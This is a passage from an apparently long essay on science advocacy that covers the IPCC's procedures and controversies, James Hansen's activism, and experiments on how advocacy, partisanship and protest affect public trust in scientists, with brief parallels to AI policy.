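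In 1980 the House intelligence committee received a report repeating the old charge that Soviet delegates used Pugwash to spread propaganda. Rotblat later conceded that a few had obviously come to push the party line, but insisted that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. An American physicist could lose a grant or an invitation over such an accusation, but it could do little harm to Velikhov, whose audience was in Moscow.

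## Climate scientists inside and outside the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known assessment body, meaning a group of experts that summarises evidence for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Its member countries elect the scientists who lead each report, and more than a thousand researchers write and review the text without pay. Unlike Pugwash, which brought scientists close to governments through private meetings, the IPCC seats scientists and government delegates in the same hall and publishes what they agree on.

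IPCC reports may inform policy choices but not recommend them. Some climate scientists have found that rule too restrictive and have campaigned as individuals, most famously James Hansen of NASA, the US space agency.

### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

In the mid-1980s a small group of scientists advised the two UN bodies on greenhouse gases, and some of the people around it were soon calling for limits on emissions. Governments, especially the US government, wanted a body that included their own officials. *Origin and Design*, a history of the panel's beginnings, says that no large scientific assessment had involved policymakers so closely before. It also cites Haas, who first described epistemic communities, and a co-author as arguing that science gains influence as it becomes more independent of policy. The IPCC's design is based on the opposite assumption, that a government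 will find it harder to dismiss a finding its own delegate has approved.

The panel was not strictly neutral at first. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked it to suggest, among other things, elements for a possible climate convention, and one of its working groups did so in 1990. At the end of that year the General Assembly gave the treaty talks to a separate negotiating committee, which left the IPCC free to confine itself to evidence. The panel's rules now define a summary for policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The usual slogan is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which means that authors may describe what a carbon tax would do but may not recommend one. In Pielke's terms, this allows the panel to act as a science arbiter or an honest broker.

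### From an outline to an approved summary

Under the procedure in IPCC (2013), governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline of the report. The governments then decide whether to commission the report and set its scope, timetable and budget. This makes it hard for them to object later that nobody asked for the report, but it also lets them exclude a question before any scientist has examined it.

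The same three groups suggest authors, and the officers of the relevant working group choose them. (One working group covers the physical science, another the impacts of climate change, and a third ways of cutting emissions.) The officers must look for a range of views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more. Such a team is harder for any one bloc to dismiss, though the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that more than three-quarters of authors still came from developed countries.

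Experts review the first draft for six to eight weeks, then experts and governments review the second for at least eight. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments, but the authors keep the final say over their chapters. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected. The 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, more than its authors could answer with care. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, one of whose authors had been a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that IPCC writers may avoid clear statements in response to critical comments.

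Authors also have to express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. In the 2007 report on physical science, "extremely likely" meant a probability above 95 per cent; in the report on impacts, "high confidence" meant about eight chances in ten of being right. This takes some of the inductive risk away from the scientists, because a minister who knows the probability can decide whether it is high enough to act on. The vocabulary works only if the claim is precise, and the InterAcademy Council found that some statements rated "high confidence" in the report on impacts were so vague that they were difficult to refute.

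Governments *accept* the full chapters, which means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. They *approve* the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters. According to an IPCC fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), they may also have to alter the chapters afterwards to match the summary, and must list those changes in writing. The sessions last for days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours people with stamina and countries with large delegations. An author may end up arguing against his own government's delegate, who sometimes also represents his employer.

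In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts sent to governments with the final approved versions of eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. The team examined the 2014 summary on impacts more closely and counted 886 changes. The scientists who wrote that summary had made 598 of these before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour or explanation. Changes made in the session were more often about policy relevance. Mach and her colleagues judged the purpose of each change themselves. They were also partly assessing their own work, since one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary.

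Their word counts are harder to dispute, and they show that governments cut material on matters they were about to negotiate in Paris. In the 2014 summary on reducing emissions, governments cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. From the synthesis report, they removed a box on the goal of the UN climate convention, which is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate.

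Governments found it harder to remove a physical finding. In September 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the carbon budget. This is the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit leaves a fixed amount still to emit. *Changing climate change*, a study of the concept, reports that delegates approved this part of the summary last. The chapter's authors had heard that resistance was coming and had prepared the chapter for it. The passage on cumulative emissions stayed in the summary and grew from 145 words to 275, according to Mach and colleagues. Although authors can veto false statements in a summary, that power does not oblige governments to keep a true statement that embarrasses them.

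The disputes have continued. In *IPCC*, Bomzan (2022) described two weeks of argument in February 2022, partly over the phrase "losses and damages", which poorer countries associate with compensation. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that a year later the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the next synthesis report. EcoWatch relied on the only news service the IPCC lets into these sessions.

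The IPCC published full assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23. In *Creating the IPCC*, the historian Spencer Weart (2013) called the process "notoriously long and labor-intensive". A seven-year gap between assessments matters more for AI, which changes every few months, than for the physics of the greenhouse effect. The UN's scientific panel on AI is to report annually.

### Accusations of advocacy, 2007 to 2010

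Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, meaning that it built assumptions into its analysis that pointed to particular policies. Smith, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, thought the charge fair but wondered whether the panel was a broker that sometimes became a stealth advocate by mistake or whether it played several roles at once. The question matters because the panel's rule against prescribing policy governs the text of its reports, and much of the trouble came from what its leaders said in public. In 2009 its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a reporter that as chairman he could take no position on a proposed limit for carbon dioxide, but as a human being he fully supported it.

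In November 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails taken from the University of East Anglia, where several IPCC authors worked. In one, a scientist promised to keep two papers out of the next assessment. The assessment cited both papers, so the review process seems to have worked in this case. British inquiries found no dishonesty in the research but criticised the scientists' lack of openness. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* is harsher, arguing that the scientists tried to minimise the influence of critics and failed to disclose their own disputes.

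Soon afterwards journalists publicised an error in the 2007 report, which claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a publication by WWF, an environmental group. One reviewer had pointed to research showing that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors noted that they had been "unable to get hold of" it. When India's government reviewed the summary, it asked for the claim to be referenced or deleted. The claim did not appear in the final summary, but it stayed in the chapter. The IPCC took more than a month to issue a statement, and did not say in it whether there had been a mistake.

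In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its twelve-member committee concluded that the process had been successful overall. It recommended a stronger role for review editors, rules on conflicts of interest, written government comments before approval sessions and guidance on who could speak for the panel. It also warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility", because audiences would take a leader's opinion for the panel's position even if the leader carefully labelled it as opinion.

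The committee cited polls in Britain and the United States that showed declining confidence in climate science. But the decline followed the emails and the glacier error, so the polls can't show what effect advocacy had. The committee itself put part of the blame on the panel's poor handling of the press. Its warning about advocacy may be right, but it rests on the judgement of experienced people.

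The IPCC agreed to many of the 22 recommendations in October 2010, as the InterAcademy Council later recorded. In November 2011 governments revised its procedures, including those for review and for approval sessions (IPCC 2011), but kept line-by-line approval.

### The 1.5°C report

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure for years, and it entered the agreement before the IPCC had assessed it properly. *Framing and Context*, a chapter in a later IPCC report, quotes the experts who had advised the negotiators through a dialogue outside the panel. They admitted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" but recommended pushing "the defence line as low as possible". Governments invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and on ways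 to stay below it, only after receiving this advice.

The Swedish sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, writing in De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022), argue that this request pushed the IPCC towards prescription. Few studies of the target existed, so the IPCC had less to summarise and did more to formulate proposals. Many of the report's "pathways" relied on nuclear power or on machines and crops that would remove carbon dioxide from the air on a scale nobody had tried. Readers could easily take these pathways for recommendations. Lidskog and Sundqvist also find it paradoxical that the report stressed the need to transform society while its pathways left the existing economic order largely alone. They want the IPCC to give policy advice openly. Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy would then no longer apply, but governments would have to approve advice about themselves line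 by line, and the cuts of 2014 suggest that they would remove much of it.

A simpler defence of the report is that governments had chosen the goal, and the IPCC told them what meeting it would take, without recommending it. Carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to about 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The report came out in October 2018, and protesters soon dropped the condition and turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had twelve years left. In 2019 Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker, submitted the report to the US Congress as her testimony. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, publicly cautioned protesters against the slogan, since nothing in the report implied that the climate would collapse on a certain date.

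At the UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC report. The final text welcomed only its "timely completion". All four had accepted the report in the IPCC two months earlier, but this had not committed them to supporting it at the talks.

### James Hansen and other open advocates

In June 1988 Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many colleagues thought he was going beyond the evidence, but he was answering a question of fact. His testimony made the front pages and did much to make global warming a political issue in the United States. The IPCC held its first meeting that November, though the UN bodies had begun planning it before he testified.

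Twenty years later Hansen was an open issue advocate. In 2008 he and several colleagues proposed cutting carbon dioxide in the air from about 385 parts per million to 350, and the campaign group 350.org took its name from the figure. Pachauri endorsed the same limit, speaking as a human being. Hansen called for a carbon tax with the proceeds returned to the public. Police arrested him at a coal mining protest in 2009 and an oil pipeline protest in 2011. He also said things that nobody could have said on behalf of the IPCC. He hoped the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen would fail, because he thought the deal on offer was worse than none, and in 2015 he called the Paris talks a fraud.

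Hansen's advocacy influenced the agenda more than the law. Congress has not passed a carbon tax, and no climate treaty contains his limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. President Obama rejected the Keystone XL pipeline in 2015, but by then Hansen was one of many thousands of opponents.

Government officials twice interfered with James Hansen's public statements. In May 1989 the White House budget office altered his written testimony to make his findings sound less certain. He had not yet begun to campaign, so advocacy cannot explain this. In December 2005 he gave a lecture urging early cuts in emissions, and NASA press officers then tried to screen his lectures and interviews. He complained to *The New York Times*, and the agency backed down. NASA probably did this because he had spoken out, though he kept his post until he retired in 2013 to campaign full time.

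Hansen's colleagues disagreed about whether scientists should advocate policies as he did. Alvarez's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* collects several of their views from around 2014. Michael Mann, another well-known climate scientist, saw nothing inappropriate in Hansen's calls for a carbon tax. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 IPCC report on physical science, refused to say what governments should do about its findings because she considered that a choice for society. Tamsin Edwards, a British climate researcher, thought that advocacy had damaged trust in the science and that audiences ignored disclaimers such as "this is only my opinion". Gavin Schmidt, a NASA colleague of Hansen's, replied in effect that audiences will invent values for a scientist who doesn't declare any. Researchers have since tested Edwards's and Schmidt's predictions about the public in survey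 experiments.

In *The tragedy of climate change science* (2021), Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White argued that scientists had kept their side of a bargain with society by supplying the evidence, and that governments had broken theirs by failing to act on it. They thought more research would not help and doubted that more advocacy would. They therefore proposed that scientists stop producing IPCC assessments until governments acted. Glavovic helped write the assessment the IPCC published two months later.

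A strike by climate scientists would have put little pressure on the governments that had tried hardest to weaken the IPCC's summaries, because they would have lost little without the reports. Some other governments do need them, especially poorer ones that cannot afford a comparable review of their own. The IPCC began another assessment in 2023.

### What 47 climate scientists were afraid of

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 climate experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Forty-one were natural scientists, and the other six mainly helped such scientists communicate. The interviews, held between April and August 2018, lasted seventy minutes on average. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the 191 codes into broader concerns. They recruited some participants through other participants, so the sample can show what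 reasons scientists give but not how common each reason is.

Interviewees who worried about advocacy said it could bias research or make it look biased, and could tempt scientists to use their authority on subjects outside their expertise. Those who favoured it spoke of defending science against misuse and of a duty to warn people. One compared a scientist who keeps quiet to a doctor who does not tell a patient about a cancer. The same person could hold views from both sides, and both sides believed they were protecting the integrity of science.

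Many interviewees feared their colleagues more than the public. One said that a senior researcher had publicly accused him and his friends of seeking fame. Younger scientists often wanted to do more advocacy, but some planned to wait until their reputations were secure. If this is typical, the scientists most willing to speak out have the most to lose, and speaking out harms their careers before the public has formed an opinion of them.

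One scientist reported that people took even his silence as support for the other side. Messling and colleagues also describe how a careful arbiter can drift into advocacy. A scientist presents her findings to officials without recommending anything, and policy stays the same. She concludes that the officials did not understand the findings and explains them again. But the officials may have understood and wanted something else, in which case by explaining again she is arguing for a policy.

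The interviews ended before the 1.5°C report appeared and before the later wave of civil disobedience by scientists, so opinions may have moved since.

### How much of this reached the treaties

In the 1990s the researcher Shardul Agrawala argued that neither the 1992 climate convention nor the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. Lidskog and Sundqvist contrast his view with that of scholars who think such causal claims are easy to make but hard to demonstrate. Governments had other reasons to negotiate, so an agreement that followed an assessment did not necessarily result from it, and governments agreed on the 1.5°C goal before the IPCC assessed it.

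Specific wording in the texts is better evidence. Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol requires countries to estimate their emissions by methods that the IPCC has accepted. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around mid-century. Those figures come from the IPCC's 2018 report, which four governments had refused to welcome. None of the open advocates discussed here, including Hansen, can point to comparable wording.

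Neither passage obliges any country to cut its emissions by a given amount. The Kyoto negotiators bargained over national targets themselves, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own. The IPCC could tell governments how to count emissions and what a goal implied for the world, but it could not say neutrally which countries should make the cuts. In 2014 governments removed even the figures that would have helped readers compare groups of countries.

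Neutrality did not guarantee access either. In February 2025 the US government kept its officials away from an IPCC meeting in China, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave both the panel and the climate convention. The Trump administration rejected climate policy as a whole, and would hardly have changed its mind if the IPCC's leaders had spoken out less.

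## Experiments on whether advocacy lowers trust in scientists

The climate scientists Tamsin Edwards and Gavin Schmidt disagreed about how the public reacts to advocacy. Researchers have tested such beliefs in experiments, most of them since 2017. They usually write several versions of a short text, called a vignette, in which a scientist either advocates something or does not. They give each participant one version at random and ask how much they trust the scientist. Because the versions are assigned at random, a clear difference in trust between the groups probably comes from the text.

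Most of these experiments measure credibility by averaging ratings of qualities such as expertise, honesty and concern for society. Credibility differs from perceived neutrality, because people can believe that a scientist wants a particular policy and still trust her evidence. In a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, members of the public in the United States and Germany saw climate scientists who advocated policies as less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and were more inclined to think these scientists were acting in society's interest. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*.

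### What people say they want from scientists

Cologna later led a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025 as *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* that about 54 per cent of its respondents supported advocacy by scientists and 20 per cent opposed it. In the United States, people who wanted scientists to be active in public life were mostly those who already trusted them. This link was weaker elsewhere, and in some countries it was reversed.

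The answers also depend on the question. In one American survey, 51 per cent agreed that scientists should take an active role in debates about public policy, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans agreeing. In another, four in ten said scientists should stick to establishing facts. Yet 74 per cent of the Americans in Cologna's 2021 study thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. In Denmark, fifteen focus groups with citizens, journalists and scientists showed strong support for neutral communication over telling people what to do.

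These expectations can affect how people react, as Anna Rabinovich, Thomas Morton and Michael Birney showed in a 2012 experiment described by Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) in *Controversy matters*. The researchers led some participants to believe that climate scientists mostly want to inform the public, and others that they mostly want to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust among participants who had expected information, but raised it among those who had expected persuasion. A purely informative message had the opposite effects. This supports Pielke's preference for open advocacy over stealth advocacy, though for a different reason. People seem to mind persuasion less than they mind getting a different kind of message from the one they expected.

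### Recommending a policy

The most frequently cited experiment is *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post in which a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, described an interview he had given to the Associated Press. The post had six versions, which ranged from only reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. Wilson's credibility was about equally high in five versions, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists in general was the same whichever version people had read.

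Participants may have disliked nuclear power, thought it lay outside a climate scientist's expertise, or found it odd that a climate scientist would recommend it. Kotcher's experiment tested only two specific policies, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

Beall, Kotcher and colleagues therefore varied both the topic and the policy. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper column by a Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. In one version he only described the dangers. In another he also proposed a law that few people would object to, such as requiring restaurants to post signs about washing hands, and in a third he proposed a contested one, such as requiring all Americans to get annual flu shots. A separate group of 202 people had already confirmed that the contested proposals were more controversial than the others.

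On an eight-point scale, Wilson's credibility was 0.38 points lower when he proposed making flu shots compulsory than when he only described the dangers of flu. This was the only one of the eight proposals that clearly lowered it. Proposing tax rebates for solar panels raised his credibility by 0.29 points, and severe weather alerts by 0.28. Even a contested proposal to restrict building near the coast raised it by 0.26. The contested climate measure and both marijuana proposals made almost no difference. The statistical evidence is stronger for the loss over flu shots than for the gains, which were barely significant and might partly reflect chance, since the team made eight comparisons.

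Participants also rated Wilson's motives. Those who read his proposal for compulsory flu shots were less likely than the comparison group to think he wanted to inform or serve the public. People who thought he wanted to serve the public found him more credible on every topic. Whether participants thought his political views had motivated him to write made no measurable difference to his credibility on any topic. Beall and her colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may be a result of trust as much as a cause.

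They suggest that Wilson lost more credibility by advocating compulsory vaccination than by advocating a coastal building ban because vaccination would affect every reader's body, while few readers own land by the sea. If they are right, a scientist who calls for a pause on the largest AI training runs might lose little credibility with the public, because the pause would bind only a few companies. This is a guess based on an experiment about flu and flooding, and a government that hosts one of those companies would see the pause as affecting its own interests.

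In January 2025, Van Sebille and colleagues gave Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, signed by an invented professor of ecology and climate. They based two versions of the text directly on Pielke's roles. In the science arbiter version, the professor explained how much cooler cities would be if every garden were green. In the issue advocate version, he added that the government should encourage this, told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. The researchers also varied the illustration, using either a bar chart or a photograph.

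The researchers had expected the two professors to be equally credible. Among the 996 people in the analysis, the advocate was rated slightly more credible, mainly because readers thought him more sensitive and more concerned about society. The evidence for this difference is weak. All four combinations of text and picture scored between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and no pair differed significantly after a correction for multiple tests. The advocate's lead was significant only when the researchers ignored the pictures and compared the two texts. Readers who cared little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the arbiter, while readers who cared a lot found him more credible.

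The advocate's text was also more personal, and its author had done what he asked of others. Earlier studies had found that people trust climate scientists less if they hear that the scientists' own carbon footprints are large. Personal stories alone do not seem to harm a scientist's credibility much. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern*, had 882 Americans read blog posts in which a climate scientist expressed hope, fear or neither, and either gave facts about heat waves or described one his family had lived through. Neither the feelings nor the stories significantly reduced his credibility.

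All these experiments concern one scientist speaking alone, but AI scientists often sign statements by the hundreds. In *How scientists' collective climate advocacy affects public trust in scientists and voting behavior* (Environmental Research Letters, 2025), Cologna and colleagues studied scientists acting together. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, in *Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025), list it among the studies in which advocacy did not erode credibility.

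### Taking a party's side

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following year, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, telling only some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less than those who were not, and they requested fewer of the journal's articles about Covid-19 vaccines when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

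Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied individual scientists instead of a journal. They first analysed the Twitter accounts of almost 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44 per cent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary American users. They then invented profiles of scientists, each with a short biography and a real tweet that was either neutral or signalled strong or moderate support for one of the two main parties. Each of 1,704 Americans rated five profiles on a scale from 0 to 10.

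Participants rated the neutral scientist the most credible. The average score was 7 per cent lower than the neutral scientist's for a moderate Democrat, 9 per cent lower for a moderate Republican, 11 per cent lower for a strong Democrat and 39 per cent lower for a strong Republican. The economists repeated the experiment with 2,000 other Americans and got almost the same results.

Much of the loss came from respondents who supported the opposing party. Democrats scored the strong Republican 60 per cent below the neutral scientist. Republicans scored the strong Democrat 26 per cent below the neutral scientist, but scored the moderate Republican slightly above. Alabrese and her colleagues also showed three simpler profiles to 135 journalists from several countries, who rated the strong Republican 33 per cent below the neutral scientist. They rated the strong Democrat 5 per cent below, a gap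 that could be due to chance. About 62 per cent of the journalists were liberals, which probably explains most of the difference between the two ratings.

People may penalise scientists for what they study as well as for their opinions, so scientists can't always avoid the penalty by keeping quiet about policy. Alabrese and colleagues also compared economists who tweeted about politically charged research with others who tweeted about less sensitive work. Republicans gave lower ratings to an economist whose research seemed to favour the other side, even when nothing else in the profile revealed the economist's party. This result fits Pielke's warning that people in a political dispute will use even bare facts against their opponents.

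Hyde (2026), in *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, concludes from *Nature*'s endorsements and from experiments that scientists should generally stay out of politics, except in rare cases where the gain to science would outweigh the loss of public trust. He wants institutions to set up ethics reviews before they take political positions. His case against endorsing candidates is strong, because the experiments found a large loss of trust and hardly any benefit. His case against recommending policies is weaker, because Kotcher's and Beall's participants seldom held such recommendations against a scientist.

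### Joining a protest

Thürmer and colleagues distinguish advocacy, in which scientists recommend solutions through conventional channels, from activism, in which they join protests or campaigns. Activism might be expected to lower trust more. Matthew Motta compared surveys from immediately before and after the March for Science, a set of rallies held across the United States in 2017. After the march, liberals viewed scientists more favourably and conservatives viewed them less favourably, though opinions of scientific research did not diverge in this way. His surveys concerned a real event, but he could not randomly assign who heard about it.

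In a 2024 experiment by Friedman, college students read a mock newspaper article about climate change and falling wind speeds. They worried more about climate change if the article said police had arrested the scientist at a protest, and they found him no less credible. But the students were a receptive audience because they leaned left and strongly supported environmental action.

In October 2024, Dablander and colleagues tested a much broader sample, giving 2,856 Americans one of six versions of a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In each case, either no scientist was involved, an environmental scientist called Alex Fraser endorsed the protest without attending, or he joined it. The researchers then asked participants about trust, drilling policy and the activists. They also entered participants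 in a draw for $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an environmental group.

Fraser's presence at the protest did not reduce trust in environmental scientists. Dablander and colleagues found that the data fitted the hypothesis of no effect about 38 times better than the alternative (a Bayes factor of about 38), which is strong support. For trust in Fraser himself, the Bayes factor was less than 2, too low to support a conclusion either way, though if anything readers trusted him slightly more when he took part. But readers did not oppose drilling more strongly, support the activists more or promise more money when a scientist was involved.

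Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which every participant rated both an activist and a non-activist. In July 2024, 491 Americans read statements by two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and talked to the press. The activist scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence and the other scientist 5.65. Participants also rated the activist as slightly more hypocritical, but they agreed with both scientists about equally.

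The raw averages are the safest way to judge the size of this effect, because the same people rated both scientists and a standardised effect size from paired ratings does not translate directly into a comparison between two separate groups. A gap of 0.21 points would result if about one participant in five had rated the activist one point lower and everyone else had given the two scientists the same score.

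The second experiment, in September 2025, found a larger negative effect. The activist, a woman in half the cases and a man in the other half, now organised street protests and had recently been arrested for helping to block a goods train. The other scientist taught, did research and organised lectures. The 636 participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10 on average, still well above the middle of the scale, against 8.15 for the other scientist. They also trusted the activist's whole field less (5.13 out of 7, against 5.52) and were less inclined to buy greener products or save energy.

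When the scientist was an activist, the credibility of the findings fell from 7.79 to 5.98 among participants who did not call themselves activists, but only from 8.88 to 8.10 among those who did. Trust in the field hardly changed among the self-described activists. People on the political left and people who trusted science also minded less, so a protesting scientist loses the most credibility with the people she still needs to convince.

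The table compares the main experiments. The comparison column matters as much as the results because each effect is measured against the comparison group and so depends on what that group read.

| Study | Participants | What the scientist or journal did | Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues (2017) | 1,235 Americans | Called for climate action or a specific policy | The same scientist reporting a finding | No loss, except when he backed nuclear power |
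| Beall and colleagues | 2,453 Americans | Proposed a mild or contested law | The same text without a proposal | From −0.38 (compulsory flu shots) to +0.29 (solar rebates) on an 8-point scale |
| Zhang (2023) | More than 4,000 Americans | *Nature* endorsed Biden | No news of the endorsement | Large loss among Trump supporters, little change among Biden supporters |
| Alabrese and colleagues | 1,704 Americans, then 2,000 more | Posted in support of a party | A scientist with neutral posts | Credibility 7 to 39 per cent lower |
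| Dablander and colleagues | 2,856 Americans | Joined a climate protest | A scientist who only endorsed it; for trust in the field, also a protest without a scientist | No loss for the field; unclear for the scientist |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | 491 Americans | Attended rallies and wrote to politicians | A scientist who gave lectures and interviews | Competence 5.44 instead of 5.65 out of 7 |
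| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | 636 Americans | Organised protests; police arrested her or him | A scientist who taught and did research | Credibility 6.71 instead of 8.15 out of 10 |
| van Sebille and colleagues | 996 Dutch adults | Urged readers and government to make gardens greener | The same professor giving only facts | Slight rise, with the two pictures combined |

### Why the results differ

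The experiments disagree partly because they tested different kinds of advocacy. Recommending a widely popular policy doesn't seem to reduce a scientist's credibility and may increase it. Recommending a contested policy sometimes reduces it, depending on details that nobody has yet explained well. Blocking a train reduces credibility more than attending a rally does, and showing strong support for a party can reduce it even more among the other party's supporters. This ranking is rough because the experiments used different scales and samples.

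Beall's results appear to conflict with Alabrese's, but the reason may be that people tolerate a scientist with political opinions more readily than one who sides with a party they oppose. Beall's readers did not trust Wilson less for having political motives, but Wilson's column never mentioned a party. Alabrese's participants read biographies and tweets chosen to reveal a scientist's party.

Much of the disagreement between findings on protests comes from the choice of comparison group. Thürmer and colleagues criticise Dablander's experiment because it had no condition with a scientist who was not an activist. Dablander's team could ask about trust in Alex Fraser only in the versions of the article that included him, and he supported the protest in all of them. They could therefore show that he lost little more trust by joining the protest than by endorsing it, but not how much he lost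 by endorsing it.

To test how much the choice of comparison matters, Thürmer's team reused the description of an arrested scientist from Friedman's experiment, which had found no loss of credibility. Their participants rated this scientist 6.71 out of 10, close to the 6.11 from Friedman's students. The loss appeared only when the team compared this rating with that of a scientist who stuck to teaching and research, a comparison new to their study, who scored 8.15.

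The criticism has less force against Dablander's other result. His team also asked readers of the article without Fraser how much they trusted environmental scientists in general, and their trust was about the same as that of the other readers. But Thürmer's participants trusted the whole field less after reading about an arrested member of it. Perhaps many of Dablander's readers barely noticed Fraser. Only 29 per cent of those who read about him mentioned a scientist's involvement in their summaries of the article, and every version, including the one without him, also reported what scientists say about warming. Thürmer's participants read a paragraph solely about the scientist, and they saw an activist and a non-activist in turn, which makes the contrast hard to miss.

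Thürmer's comparisons also varied more than the scientists' activism. In the first experiment, the activist said that her research was "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics", while the other scientist claimed to speak as "a neutral expert". Participants may have marked the activist down for admitting that her politics and research overlapped rather than for going to rallies. In the second, the activist urged people to take drastic action, while the non-activist openly answered questions and gave them evidence-based information. The gap of 1.44 points therefore combines the effects of the arrest, the dramatic appeal and the rather flattering description of the non-activist. A scientist who attends a march but keeps it separate from her research might lose less trust than these figures suggest.

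Thürmer and colleagues recommend this kind of separation and suggest that scientists present themselves as private citizens when they protest. Their experiments didn't test whether this works, and Edwards doubted that it does. Thürmer's team also cite 2024 work by Senja Post and Nils Bienzeisler on the "honest broker versus the epistocrat". An epistocrat is an expert who treats scientific knowledge as settling a political decision. Thürmer and colleagues say that acting as an honest broker instead can do a lot to avoid distrust. This supports Pielke's broker, but it gives no reason to think that open advocates lose as much trust as epistocrats do, since an advocate can recommend a treaty without claiming that science requires it.

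### From survey panels to treaty talks

An adviser on AI policy would need to be careful with these results. Most of the experiments measured reactions to one text within minutes, with no reply from opponents. In a real dispute, opponents of a policy would remind people for years that a scientist had campaigned for it. Beall and colleagues acknowledge that they included no opposing message. Van Sebille and colleagues could not follow their readers over time, and they point out that the public hears from climate scientists repeatedly. Repeated advocacy might erode trust, or people might get used to it.

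Nearly all the participants in the table's studies were American, and the rest were Dutch. The United States is unusually divided over science, so the losses may be smaller elsewhere. One of the few wider comparisons is a 2024 study by Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald of trust in scientists under different political regimes. Dablander and colleagues report that, in that study, activism raised scientists' credibility in some countries and lowered it in none. The 68-country survey is broader still, but it asked people what they wanted from scientists, which may differ from how they respond when a scientist opposes something they care about.

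None of these experiments featured an AI researcher or tested officials or diplomats. The 135 journalists in Alabrese's study are the nearest thing to a professional audience. They penalised a strong Republican heavily, so professional experience does not seem to remove partisan reactions. Officials may still differ from both journalists and the public, because they deal with the same experts repeatedly and can check what they say. Bruce Smith's congressional staff directors cared more about accuracy than neutrality. But officials may not want to be seen with a campaigner even if they trust his evidence. Jerome Wiesner worried about the publicity that Linus Pauling would bring to Pugwash.

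Both experiments on partisanship involved American parties, which matter little in talks between governments. In those talks, the closest equivalent to party is probably the scientist's nationality, or a suspicion that her proposal would benefit one country's companies. If people react to national allegiance as Alabrese's participants reacted to party, a Chinese official might discount an American scientist's call for a pause even if Americans considered her impartial. The experiments give some reason to expect this but did not test it.

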